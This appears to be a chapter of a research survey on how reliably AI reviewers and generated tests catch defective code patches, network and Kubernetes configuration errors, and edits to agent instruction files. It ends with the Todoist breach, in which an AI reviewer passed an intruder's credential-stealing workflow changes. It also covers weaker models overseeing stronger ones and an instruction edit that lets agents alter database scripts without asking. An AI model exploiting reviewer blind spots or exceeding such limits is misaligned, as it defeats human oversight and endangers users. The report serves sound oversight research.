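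Most of the false alarms came from Llama, which reviewed 85 of the 121 attempts and wrongly rejected 19 acceptable patches. The automatic stages wrongly rejected two. Replacing Llama with a stronger model might have changed the overall result considerably.

The generated tests did not help much either. Patches that failed their test were defective 82% of the time, but patches that passed were acceptable only 30% of the time. That is about the same as the rate for all held-out attempts that changed any code, so a pass gave the system almost no information. One test covers only a small part of what an issue requires. In one Django task, the generated test passed a patch that the official tests rejected. In another, the test was so strict that it rejected even the project's own fix.

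Current models write better tests, but fewer misses still come with more false alarms. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 issues, then ran the tests on more than 82,000 patches from other agents.

| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9 | 66.8 |
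| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7 | 62.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1 | 76.5 |

*Percent, averaged over issues.*

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected every wrong patch for only 48% of the issues. They reproduced the original problem and judged every patch correctly for only 9%, which was the best result of any model. This standard is very demanding, because an average issue had 89 wrong patches and 45 correct ones. These scores are also probably lower than they would be on ordinary work, because Lu and colleagues had removed issues that most models found easy.

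Some errors come from gaps in the issues. In one issue, users of the web server Caddy wanted to set several default network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test required an error if the setting was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. It also did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests did, so it accepted an incorrect patch. The issue mentioned neither behavior, so a careful reviewer could not have known which one the official tests would check.

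Revising tests to reject fewer correct patches can also let more wrong ones pass. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), tests written by a model at first rejected 68% of the correct patches from one coding agent and 81% of those from another. Making the tests less rigid cut these rates by 34 and 32 percentage points, but the share of wrong patches that passed rose by 16 and 18 points. The revision was worthwhile if both errors matter equally, but a team that relies on the tests to stop bad changes might disagree.

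An independent check can be a proof instead of a test. For network configurations, a program can sometimes prove that a requirement holds in every case, but only if someone has stated the requirement.

### Stronger reviewers

Nobody seems to have repeated Guo and colleagues' full experiment with the strongest models of late 2026. The best evidence on newer reviewers that see only the issue and the patch comes from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), in which three models judged patches for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from 35 configurations of a simple coding agent, most with different underlying models, and the official tests again determined which patches were correct.

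| Reviewer | Failing patches accepted | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0 | 13.1 |

*Percent, median across the 35 configurations.*

GPT-6 Sol, which is not OpenAI's strongest model, therefore caught about 60% of the failing patches. That is more than twice GPT-4.1's catch rate from diffs in the small Django set. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two models reviewed different patches and not all the failures came from missing work. But GPT-6 Sol was clearly useful for telling good patches from bad ones, which the older reviewers could hardly do with organized evidence.

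The catch rate also depended heavily on which agent had written the patch. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of the failing patches from one agent configuration and 69% of those from another. On the same issues, all three reviewers accepted failing patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. Li found the same pattern with eight configurations built on a different agent framework, OpenHands.

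This is a correlation, and Li did not establish its cause. It plausibly occurs because a capable agent's failed patch has fewer obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder to see. If so, a reviewer's measured catch rate will go out of date when the agent improves, even if the reviewer stays the same. That is a particular problem for plans in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one.

Li also ran a randomized experiment in which the reviewers saw some patches both with and without the agent's final message. The message changed the share of failing patches they accepted by less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A short final message apparently neither helps nor misleads these reviewers much on average, though a full log might.

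Faulty tests probably don't explain most of the misses. Li showed GPT-5.5 the project's own fix and had it examine a sample of the disagreements between the reviewers and the official labels. It disputed the label for 23% of the failing patches that most reviewers had accepted. Adjusting for such disputes lowered GPT-6 Sol's average rate of accepting bad patches only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5.5 also disputed the label for 49% of the passing patches that most reviewers had rejected, so many of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. But GPT-5.5 is also a language model and may share the reviewers' mistakes.

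Even the three Claude 5.5 models that Shen and colleagues tested, which could run code, accepted many wrong patches. Whether work counts as missing depends on how one reads the task, and this may explain some of the errors. At high effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 named the defect in 16 of the 28 reviews in which it accepted a wrong patch. It may have decided that the issue didn't require the behavior in question. The three models also rejected correct patches 27 times, 18 of them for a real defect that the project's official fix also has.

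AI reviewers may also comment less than people do on what is missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the files that instruct coding agents and found that 25% of people's comments were about something missing, compared with 5% of AI reviewers' comments.

Running the code can reveal missing work, but AI reviewers don't do it often. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 tools for searching the project and running code, it used them less than once per patch on average and reached a verdict on only about half of the patches. The newer agents that Yang and colleagues tested ran code in about 8% of their turns and spent most of the others reading and searching. Running code sometimes helped them find bugs. While reviewing a change to Git Extensions, a graphical program for using Git, Claude Opus 5 installed the necessary development tools and ran a build test, which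 proved that a library file was missing from the files that would go to users. Other models had missed this bug.

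## Errors in network and cloud configuration files

Running a patch can reveal that it doesn't do what the task required, but many configuration edits come with no test to run. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual safeguards at large companies: a program checks new values against rules, tests check how the software behaves with them, and a person reads the diff. Engineers have to write the rules and tests by hand for hundreds or thousands of settings, and even mature projects leave many settings uncovered. At Meta, staff commit thousands of configuration diffs a day, more often than they change code.

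### Why configuration diffs are hard to judge

The effect of a configuration edit often depends on text that the edit doesn't touch, as in Cloudflare's Atlanta outage. That text can even be in other machines' files. *RoutingBench* (Ding, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one router starts to prefer a different neighbor for some of its traffic. The traffic then passes through routers it didn't use before, and a fixed route on one of them determines where it goes next. A reviewer would have to read several routers' files to predict this. In the Microsoft data centers the paper describes, more than 95% of router configuration files are over 5,000 lines long.

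The size of an edit also says little about its consequences. Suppose that an operator renames a list of addresses on 40 routers, and that each router's file mentions the list three times. The diff removes 120 lines and adds 120, but if the operator has changed every mention, traffic flows exactly as before. A second edit deletes one line:

```
 ip route 10.7.0.0 255.255.0.0 10.1.1.2
-ip route 10.8.0.0 255.255.0.0 10.1.1.2
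 ip route 10.9.0.0 255.255.0.0 10.1.1.2
```

The deleted line gave the router a route to the addresses that begin with 10.8. An unchanged line elsewhere in the file makes the router announce those addresses to neighboring networks, but only while it has a route to them. If the deleted route was the only one, a change that looks like routine tidying in the diff stops the announcement, and the neighbors can no longer reach any machine at those addresses.

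Size is a poor guide to risk in ordinary code too. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026), a case study of models built to identify risky code changes at Amazon's Prime Video, found that the number of lines added or deleted was a noisy predictor. Large diffs may still be harder to review, as Yang and colleagues found.

Nobody seems to have published a catch rate for current AI reviewers reading real configuration diffs. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes mostly from tests where models repaired broken configurations, traced traffic or checked whole files.

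### Repairing faulty networks

Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, gave nine models a test called Cornetto, which consists of 231 faulty network configurations to repair. Because companies rarely publish their configurations, the researchers generated working ones for real network layouts with 20 to 754 devices. They then added one to eight faults to each, drawn from a catalog of 27 kinds. These include a deleted route, like the one above, and a rule at the top of a traffic filter that blocks everything.

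The faults changed an average of 0.44% of the lines in a configuration, or about 50 out of 16,100, but in the worst case they disrupted half of what the network was supposed to do.

Several different edits can repair the same fault, so comparing a model's answer with the original text would be a bad way to score it. Protogeros and colleagues used Batfish instead, a program that reads all the configuration files and computes where each router would send traffic for each destination. They applied it to three versions of each network:

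1. The working version gave them a list of requirements, such as "router A can reach these addresses" or "traffic from A to these addresses passes through router C".
2. The faulty version violated some of those requirements. The model received the violated ones as symptoms, along with the network's layout and the faulty files.
3. The version with the model's repair showed which symptoms were gone and which other requirements the repair had broken.

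The fix score is the number of symptoms fixed, divided by the total number of symptoms plus the number of newly broken requirements. If a network has ten symptoms and a model fixes eight but breaks two other requirements, its fix score is 8/12, or 67%. A case counts as resolved only if the model fixes every symptom and breaks no other requirements.

| Model | Locating faulty routers (F1) | Fix score | Newly broken | Cases resolved |
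|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.5 | 57.8 | 8.6 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.7 | 55.4 | 11.3 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.9 | 47.2 | 13.9 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 5.3 | 22.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8 | 44.2 | 3.5 | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.1 | 37.2 | 5.4 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.5 | 33.9 | 12.8 | 16.9 |

*Percent. Two weaker models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS-20B, had F1 scores of 17 and 15 for locating the faulty routers and resolved very few cases.*

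The best model resolved about a quarter of the cases. It was much better at locating the faulty routers, although its F1 of 76.5% could mean it caught as few as 62% of them. These models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

Performance fell as the networks grew and their configurations got longer. Larger networks also have more configuration text and more requirements, so the results don't show which of these made the task harder.

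As the number of faults rose, the models' written diagnoses covered a much smaller share of the real faults, while the share of reported faults that were real rose slightly. Pushkar and colleagues saw a similar pattern with planted flaws in code. Protogeros and colleagues think that extra faults make it easier to find at least one, and that models then often stop at a partial diagnosis. Faults can also hide each other's symptoms, which would make some harder for any reader to find. The scores for the diagnoses are less certain than the others because they came from three judge models, two of which were also being tested.

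The models almost always did better with the configuration of the whole network than with only the faulty files, even though the shorter version showed which files had faults. This suggests that a reviewer may do worse if it sees only the files an edit has changed.

Cornetto's task differs from reviewing an edit in two ways. The models were told that something was wrong and given a list of symptoms, while a reviewer has to work out whether an edit does any harm. But the models did not have the earlier working version, so they had to search thousands of lines for changes that a diff would have listed. We therefore can't read the 25.5% as a catch rate, and a reviewer might catch more or fewer of the same faults.

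### Simulating the effects of an edit

In a follow-up, *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) let models work as agents on the same cases. The agents could open files one at a time and revise their edits over 30 steps. This raised GPT-5 mini's fix score from 34% to 45%.

Letting the agent run Batfish on its repairs made it safer but less effective. The share of newly broken requirements fell from 4.4% to 1.3%, while the fix score dropped to 41%. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checks made the agent more cautious. When it also had all the files from the start, it scored 49%. Batfish checked the repairs against the same requirements that the researchers used for the final score, so the agent could look up its result at any time, but it still left about half of the damage unrepaired.

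A simulator may be more useful to a reviewer than to an agent making repairs. A team can simulate the network before and after an edit to list the changes in behavior, much as a diff lists the changes in text. In the deleted-route example, the list would include the loss of contact with the 10.8 addresses. The reviewer would then only have to judge whether each change was intended.

However, a simulation can reveal faults only in the parts of the network and under the conditions it covers. Protogeros and colleagues checked each network in a single state, without simulating broken links, so they would have missed any fault that appears only when a link fails. Simulating large networks also takes a lot of time and memory. In tests by Ding and colleagues, Batfish took more than an hour to trace one flow of traffic through a network of 3,000 routers and more than four hours with 6,000. With 8,000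 routers, it ran out of memory on a machine with one terabyte of RAM. Microsoft's data centers each have more than 10,000 network devices, so engineers use their experience to choose a subset to check.

Ding and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this tracing instead. They gave an agent one or more configuration changes, a source and a destination, and asked for the exact path of the traffic before and after the change. GPT-5.4, with tools for looking up the relevant parts of each file, was right 99.5% of the time in networks of up to 50,000 routers. It did worse when several changes affected the same traffic or when the traffic crossed between two data centers. In those cases, its accuracy fell from over 90% with dozens of routers to somewhat over 70% with thousands.

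The 99.5% may overstate the agent's performance. Batfish couldn't provide the right answers for the largest networks, so for those the researchers used configurations whose effects they could work out themselves. These may also have been easier for the agent.

More importantly, the agent was told which path to check. Ding and colleagues generated their networks with a formula that puts 20,000 routers of a 50,000-router network at its edge, where traffic enters and leaves. That makes about 400 million source-destination pairs, and the agent had up to an hour to check one. An agent working this way can't check every path, so a reviewer would first have to guess which ones an edit might affect.

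### Judging a proposed change

In *Aether*, Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) at the network equipment maker Cisco and the Swiss telecom company Swisscom ran the test closest to configuration review. Their system received a description of a planned network change and a candidate configuration meant to implement it. Agents based on GPT-4o decided what to test, ran the tests with Batfish and other tools, and blocked the candidate if any test failed. Each of the eight scenarios had one correct and one faulty candidate. The researchers worded each request in four ways and ran every combination ten times.

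The system blocked 94% of the faulty candidates with a precision of 64%. With equal numbers of correct and faulty candidates, this means it also blocked more than half of the correct ones. Blocking every candidate would have given a precision of 50%.

Even the 94% may be too high. A faulty candidate counted as caught if any test failed, whatever the reason. Mistaken test failures blocked many correct candidates, so they probably also blocked some faulty ones whose real fault the system had missed.

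The catch rate was lowest, at 60%, for a fault on a backup path. Such a fault has no effect until the main path goes down, so people can easily miss it too.

Auge and colleagues also recreated two past incidents from a large internet provider in a laboratory network of 25 routers. In one, two routers announced that they could reach a large group of addresses, but the newer router had no routes to some of them. Other routers split their traffic between the two, and half of the traffic flows disappeared. A simple connection test would have passed half the time. The system blocked the faulty candidate in every run of both incidents, and the 100% error detection reported in the paper's abstract comes from these runs. But two incidents are too few to support a general claim, and precision in the other incident was only 57%.

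In Aether, the agents got much of their evidence from simulations and a database of the network. Ciri, a tool by Lian and colleagues, is closer to an ordinary AI reviewer because it puts a configuration file or diff directly into the model's prompt. With Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, it caught 45 of 51 real misconfigurations. But Lian and colleagues studied only values that break an explicit rule, such as a port number outside the permitted range. They found that models did worse when a value was wrong only in combination with another setting or only in a certain version of the software. In both Cloudflare outages, every remaining line was valid on its own, so this kind of checking would probably not have helped.

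In an early example, a misleading comment in a configuration file led GPT-3.5 to report a correct error rate of 0.01 as a mistake. The comment suggested that the rate should be between 0 and 100, but the software expected a fraction between 0 and 1.

### Rule-based tools and their answer keys

Many teams check their configurations with rule-based tools, which catch only the errors that someone has written a rule for. *Proposal of an Automatic Verification Method for Network Configuration Model* (2025) describes a test of such a tool on 16 errors that ChatGPT had suggested and network experts had selected. The tool caught 14, and caught the other two only after the researchers added rules for them.

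Language models might fill such gaps. In *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, Ghorab and Saied (2026) report that a model found far more misconfigurations in Kubernetes files than the existing tools did. Kubernetes is a popular system for running software across many machines. They trained four language models on files from GitHub, and counted a file or part of a file as misconfigured if at least one of three rule-based tools flagged it. They also planted extra errors but kept only those that a tool could detect.

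The best model, a version of Llama 3, had a catch rate of 99.9% and a precision of 99.8% when it judged one item in a file at a time. These figures measure how well it imitated the three tools. They can't show whether it would catch an error that all three miss, because the answer key marks such errors as safe.

Ghorab and Saied then compared the model with the three tools on 2,097 files held out of its training. The model reported 3,209 misconfigurations, while no single tool reported more than 1,082. Ghorab and Saied conclude that the model recognized complex problems that the tools overlook. But the tools together found 1,686 different problems, so if the counts are comparable, at least 1,500 of the model's reports matched none of them. Those reports would all be false alarms under the rule that produced the answer key. Some may well be real problems, but Ghorab and Saied do not report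 checking them.

When the model did miss errors that the tools had flagged, the errors were often in the files that set access permissions. The same study rates mistakes in system-wide permissions as a very high risk.

Judging small pieces may also have made the task easier. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026), ChatGPT found 42% of the security weaknesses in complete infrastructure scripts and Gemini found 51%. On shorter snippets from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, ChatGPT found 80% and Gemini found 71%. The snippets came from a different source, so length may not be the only reason for the higher rates.

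A related study of repairs has the same weakness in how it defines a correct answer. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) counted a repair as correct if the file had a valid format and the three tools no longer reported a problem. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 44% of cases when it saw only the file and in 90% when the prompt also named the type of problem. The rate reached 98.6% when the prompt also described the problem and a program corrected the file's format before and after the model worked on it. But a file can pass these checks and still fail in use. For instance, a model might satisfy a rule that requires a memory limit by setting one so low that the software crashes. Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not guarantee correct behavior.

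Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SmartHomeSecure*, planted one formatting error, such as a missing colon or wrong indentation, in each of 100 files for Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices. The rule-based part of their system found all 100 errors before any language model saw the files. The language models' task was to repair the files, which they did in 85% to 93% of cases. The system's detection score was 100% with three of the four models tried and 88% with the fourth, because that model failed to return a usable repair for 12 long files.

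Formatting errors are the easiest for a program to find because they break the rules of the file format. An automation that unlocks the door at the wrong time can be correctly formatted, and the test included no errors of that kind. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of real problems that Home Assistant users had discussed online, in which existing tools detected at most 14 of 129 bugs.

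## Edits to the instruction files that steer coding agents

A program can catch a missing colon or an impossible port number in a configuration file because the file must follow fixed rules. Coding agents also take instructions from prose files, which have hardly any such rules. Most agents look for a file named AGENTS.md, while Anthropic's Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. These files typically list set-up commands, coding conventions and things the agent should or shouldn't do. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that most agents add the file to their prompt at the start of a session and keep it there throughout.

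One changed sentence can therefore affect all of an agent's later work on a project. Here is an invented example:

```
 ## Workflow
 - Run the type checker after every change
-- Ask before changing anything in migrations/
+- Change files in migrations/ when a task requires it
 - Run single tests, not the whole suite
```

If the `migrations` folder holds the scripts that alter the project's database, agents may now change those scripts without asking anyone. No compiler or test will flag the edit, because the code hasn't changed. The effect is also hard to predict, since agents don't follow prose as strictly as a program follows its settings. According to Anthropic's guidance, which dos Santos and colleagues quote, Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory rules, so the effect of a new sentence can depend on another sentence further down.

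A team could run an agent on sample tasks before and after an edit and compare the results. That would show how the agent behaves on those tasks, but someone still has to read the new instruction to judge whether it is accurate, necessary or wise.

The files also need repeated review. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers had changed 59% to 67% of them in more than one commit. Most of the changes add text, according to *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026), so old instructions may pile up.

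### How much review the edits receive

For *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou of Peking University collected 2,870 pull requests from 2,246 fairly popular GitHub projects. Each one changed at least one instruction file and had at least one comment from someone other than its author. They report that 71.9% received no substantive review of the instruction file, meaning that nobody raised a concern about it. (The counts in the paper give 72.4%.)

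Of the pull requests, 721 received no real review from anyone but the author. Another 949 received comments only on other matters, mostly the code. The remaining 1,200 had a comment on the instruction file, but in about a third of these, the comments were only approvals or summaries.

Instruction edits usually arrive with other work, which plausibly makes them easier to overlook. In 69% of the pull requests, the author had also changed other kinds of files, with a median of four. The largest pull request changed 1.34 million lines. Yang, He and Zhou don't report whether edits that arrived on their own got more attention. Reviewers also often had a whole instruction file to read, since 72% of the changed instruction files were new.

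The 71.9% figure may include files that somebody read, because a maintainer who read one closely, agreed with it and approved the pull request would count as having given no substantive review. On the other hand, the sample leaves out pull requests on which only the author commented. Dos Santos and colleagues also found little discussion in 100 popular projects. Of 383 pull requests linked to changes in the instruction files, 17 had a relevant discussion between people, and only two of those discussions concerned problems with the file.

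About a third of the pull requests in the larger sample included an explicit statement that AI had written or helped to write the change. In 148 of those, the only reviewer was an AI.

### What people and AI reviewers comment on

Yang, He and Zhou sorted the reviewers' concerns into 16 kinds, without seeing whether a person or an AI had written each comment. These are nine of the kinds.

| Concern | Example | People | AI |
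|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, formatting or layout | The word "multpile" | 2.8 | 19.0 |
| Conflict with another rule or file | A Node.js version that differs from the project's settings | 4.5 | 11.6 |
| Command or link that doesn't work | A link with the wrong capital letters | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| Missing content | No list of what a test needs before it can run | 24.6 | 5.4 |
| Wrong fact | An incomplete account of what a command does | 7.8 | 2.5 |
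| Trivial content | A list of dependencies that serves no purpose | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Unwarranted rule | Doubt over whether agents should use a feature called `onlyIf` | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Outdated content | A warning about a problem that a newer tool had solved | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Invented content | A `public` folder that the project doesn't have | 1.5 | 0.3 |

*Percent of each group's comments. The examples in the top three rows come from AI reviewers and the others from people.*

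AI reviewers mostly raised problems they could find by reading the text or comparing it with another file. Human reviewers more often questioned whether the content was true, complete or needed. Of the AI comments, 40% were summaries with no judgment of the change.

These percentages measure what reviewers chose to say, often on different pull requests, not what an AI reviewer could find if asked.

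### The benchmark

To test ability more directly, Yang, He and Zhou turned the human comments into an answer key, starting with 1,987 that raised a concern. Two people checked each one by looking at the project, searching the web and seeing whether the author had agreed or changed the file. They dropped 25, which left 1,962 concerns from 468 pull requests. The researchers could rebuild 446 of these pull requests as they stood when reviewed, and these contained 1,912 of the concerns.

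Three products then reviewed each pull request once. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, recovered 3.9% of the concerns with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Code recovered 3.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex recovered 1.3% with GPT-5.5. Each product had the full repository and the pull request's title and description, but no web access. Two human judges gave a product credit only if they could quote a passage from its review that raised the same concern, though the wording and proposed fix could differ.

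Even together, the three products recovered only 132 concerns, or 6.9%. Models recovered far more in SWE-PRBench, 21% to 31%, which also used human comments as its answer key. Yang, He and Zhou conclude that AI reviewers are "structurally blind" to concerns that require human judgment, and that the limit comes from the task rather than any one model.

The results by type of concern don't fit that conclusion very well.

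| Concern | In the answer key | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 76 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Command or link that doesn't work | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong fact | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Invented content | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing content | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| Trivial content | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unwarranted rule | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

*Number of concerns that each product recovered.*

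The products' failures went beyond matters of judgment. They also recovered almost none of the formatting concerns, although formatting is what AI reviewers comment on most in real projects. OpenCode and Claude Code each recovered 5.1% of the concerns about unwarranted rules, which was better than their overall rates.

OpenCode recovered 4.9% of the concerns about correctness and 2.2% of those about whether the content belonged in the file. Both rates are very low, but the first needs explaining because a reviewer can often check correctness against the project. OpenCode caught none of the 38 cases of invented content, which is only weak evidence that it is especially bad at catching them. A reviewer that caught 3.9% of all concerns would miss all 38 about one time in five.

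The three products also caught mostly different concerns. Of the 132 concerns, 105 were found by only one product. We would expect much more overlap if AI reviewers could detect only a fixed set of concerns.

### What the products look for by default

Yang, He and Zhou ran each product's standard review command, which mainly looks for bugs in code, and don't describe asking it to pay special attention to the instruction file. That focus on bugs may be a large part of why the products didn't comment on edits to the file.

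The December 2025 version of OpenCode's *prompts* makes bugs the reviewer's "primary focus". The reviewer must be certain before reporting a bug and must not flag style preferences unless they clearly break the project's conventions. The prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025) likewise instructs Codex to put severe problems first and generally avoid minor comments. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex won't normally report documentation typos on GitHub unless the project's AGENTS.md file contains an instruction to do so.

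Mintlify's *code review*, an unofficial guide to the command-line version of Codex, lists further things that the reviewer ignores, including intentional design decisions and breaches of unwritten conventions. If the guide is accurate, a Codex reviewer following its instructions would leave out many of the concerns in the answer key.

Claude Code recovered none of the 76 formatting concerns, even though a copy of its review prompt from March 2025, *review Command*, called for comments on code quality and style as well as correctness. The prompt may have changed before the benchmark, but this result suggests that instructions to ignore style don't fully explain the missed concerns.

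The products also tend to make few comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex comments on only 36% of the pull requests it wrote entirely by itself. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system built on OpenCode that averages 1.2 findings per review, a number the company deliberately keeps low. In the benchmark, people had raised an average of 4.3 concerns per pull request about the instruction files alone. A reviewer making 1.2 comments per pull request could recover at most 28% of them, even if every comment matched the answer key, and any comment about code would not count. The actual scores are well below 28%, so the low number of comments can't be the only cause.

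Telling an AI reviewer what to look for can greatly increase the share of problems it finds. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes an OpenAI test on changes that broke a project's own rules. Codex found 98% of the required problems when given the rules in writing, compared with 58% in the baseline. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the rules named the problems in advance, so the result is weak evidence about problems nobody has anticipated. Still, it shows that a default review can be a poor measure of what the same product finds with better instructions.

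Those rules go in AGENTS.md, where OpenCode's prompt also tells the reviewer to look for the project's conventions. The managed review service described in Anthropic's *Code Review* checks new code against CLAUDE.md. When one of these files is itself under review, the reviewer may therefore treat an edited instruction as a standard to apply instead of a claim to check. Yang, He and Zhou believe this happened in several cases. They mention a controlled trial of the effect but give no results from it.

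### Concerns on which people differ

About half of the answer key concerns content that is missing or may not belong in the file, and reasonable people can disagree about both. For example, one maintainer asked whether agents should be using `onlyIf` at all, but another might not have objected.

Yang, He and Zhou did not have a second person review the same pull requests, so we don't know how many of the concerns another human would have raised. They write that reviewers need not agree on a single list of what to catch. If so, an AI reviewer's failure to reproduce one person's list doesn't prove that it can't spot problems. The AI also got no credit for valid concerns that weren't on the list, as in SWE-PRBench.

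The answer key probably overrepresents concerns that AI reviewers miss, because it contains only what people wrote. By the paper's counts, nearly half of the pull requests used to build it also had an AI reviewer. If the AI had commented first, a person would have had little reason to repeat its points. The same problem affects another of the paper's findings. Among 139 pull requests with AI-written instruction files and both human and AI reviewers, people caught something the AI had missed in 78%. The paper doesn't report how often the AI caught something that people had missed.

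However, the concerns were more than idle preferences. Where the outcome is known, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three products missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one product caught. Authors may make a change simply because a maintainer asks for it, and the researchers had used such changes as one sign that a concern was valid. Still, the figures give no reason to think that the products were better at catching the important concerns.

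Some of the misses must also come from missing information, since the paper says that the products miss what depends on knowledge in developers' heads. It argues that lack of context can't explain the misses because the products had the whole repository, but a repository doesn't necessarily contain a team's plans or its reasons for doing without a rule.

### Failing to notice and choosing not to comment

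The benchmark contains only finished reviews, so it usually can't show whether a reviewer missed a faulty instruction, judged it acceptable, or decided the fault wasn't worth mentioning. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters and didn't discuss the instructions, which is consistent with any of these explanations.

A few reviews do discuss the relevant passage. In a pull request for Microsoft's Azure tools for the Go language, a human reviewer objected because the instruction file mentioned an old `services` folder that didn't exist. OpenCode mentioned the same folder but praised the file for describing the folder structure correctly. It had evidently read the passage but misjudged it.

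Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. A file called Java 21 the latest version with long-term support, and Codex and Claude Code both proposed changing this to Java 25. Yang, He and Zhou call the Java 25 claim a fabrication. But Java 25 has been a long-term-support version since September 2025, so the models may have been judging an older pull request by newer facts.

On these figures, a team that relies on the default command's comments would not hear about at least 96% of the concerns its maintainers would have raised, whatever the reason for the misses. The reason matters for deciding whether better instructions would help. A test could have the same models judge, one instruction at a time, whether each is accurate and necessary, with no limit on the number of comments. If they caught many more of the maintainers' concerns, that would mean the default settings had hidden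 much of what the models could find. Nobody seems to have published such a test for instruction files.

The closest example is a specialized reviewer at Cloudflare, also built on OpenCode, which warns engineers when a change to a project makes its AGENTS.md file out of date. Its instructions also tell it to object to generic advice such as "write clean code". It produced 6,878 findings in a month, so AI reviewers will comment on outdated and trivial instructions when asked to. Cloudflare doesn't report how many of the findings were correct or how many problems the reviewer missed. Under the company's published rules, a change of ten lines or fewer normally goes only to a coordinator and one general code reviewer, so a one-sentence edit to AGENTS.md would probably never reach the specialist.

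## Deliberately harmful changes and the Todoist breach

Most of the flaws in the previous sections were mistakes or imitations of mistakes, but a reviewer may also have to catch changes meant to do harm. In November 2026, an intruder submitted harmful changes to the code repositories of Todoist, a to-do list app with more than 50 million users. The company's AI reviewer reportedly found nothing unusual in them.

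### The breach

On Sunday, November 22, the intruder began using a stolen credential for the system where Todoist keeps its code, and altered build workflows in three repositories. A build workflow is a file listing steps that a server runs automatically when the code changes, such as testing the program or publishing a new version. Some of those steps need passwords or keys, and the altered workflows collected such credentials. The intruder used them to take over an employee's work account and reach the company's cloud systems.

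The times of the main events come from *Todoist : une cyberattaque expose les données de milliers d’utilisateurs* (Lazzaroni, 2026), except the time in the last row, which comes from a later news article.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 22, 14:04 | The intruder starts using the stolen credential |
| November 23, 06:06 | The intruder obtains a credential with administrator rights |
| November 23, 09:08 | The intruder can reach the production databases |
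| November 23, 12:45 to 12:51 | The intruder downloads the account records |
| November 23, 17:01 | Monitoring software detects an unexpected administrator account |
| November 24, 20:27 | Todoist adds a check for data theft to its AI reviewer |

The downloaded records held the email addresses and scrambled passwords of about 6% of users, or roughly three million accounts. According to Todoist's incident report, quoted at length in SafeinAI's *Todoist says an attacker copied sign-in details from some older accounts* (2026), the investigation "found no changes to application code", so all the harmful edits the company describes were configuration edits.

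Todoist's founder and chief executive, Amir Salihefendić, revealed the AI reviewer's part in the breach several days later in posts on X. The details here come from a single article on a small technology site, *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits* (Faisal, 2026). According to Faisal, Salihefendić wrote that the reviewer treated the intruder's pull requests "like completely normal PRs", while a junior developer would have raised the alarm. He blamed the reviewer's instructions for not doing enough to make it look for data exfiltration, the copying of data out of a company's systems.

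The article's headline is slightly misleading. The changes the reviewer saw collected credentials, which the intruder used the next day to access users' data. The reviewer had a chance to stop the breach early, but it did not approve a program that copied three million records.

### What Todoist's reviewer was for

Nineteen days before the breach, Todoist published *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2* (Prasad, 2026), an account of its reviewer, Doistbot. Prasad explains that by August 2025 the company's engineers could not keep up with the growing number of pull requests. They built Doistbot to "complement human code reviews". It now does about 4,500 reviews a month, at an average cost of less than two dollars each.

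The first version received the diff and a prompt that set out the company's conventions, architecture and best practices. Prasad shows two of its comments, one about a function that appeared in two places and the other about a screen that still had a placeholder instead of a workspace's name. Both are useful, but neither concerns security. The description of a version from September 2025 lists "built-in security checks", but it's unclear whether those examined the proposed changes or protected the reviewer itself.

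Doistbot changed a lot after that. For a time it saw only the diff, so it "reasoned from stale or incomplete context", according to Prasad. The engineers later rebuilt it as an agent. Salihefendić said that by the time of the breach it was running on "some of the best models right now", and he believed OpenAI's Astra 6.2 was one of them.

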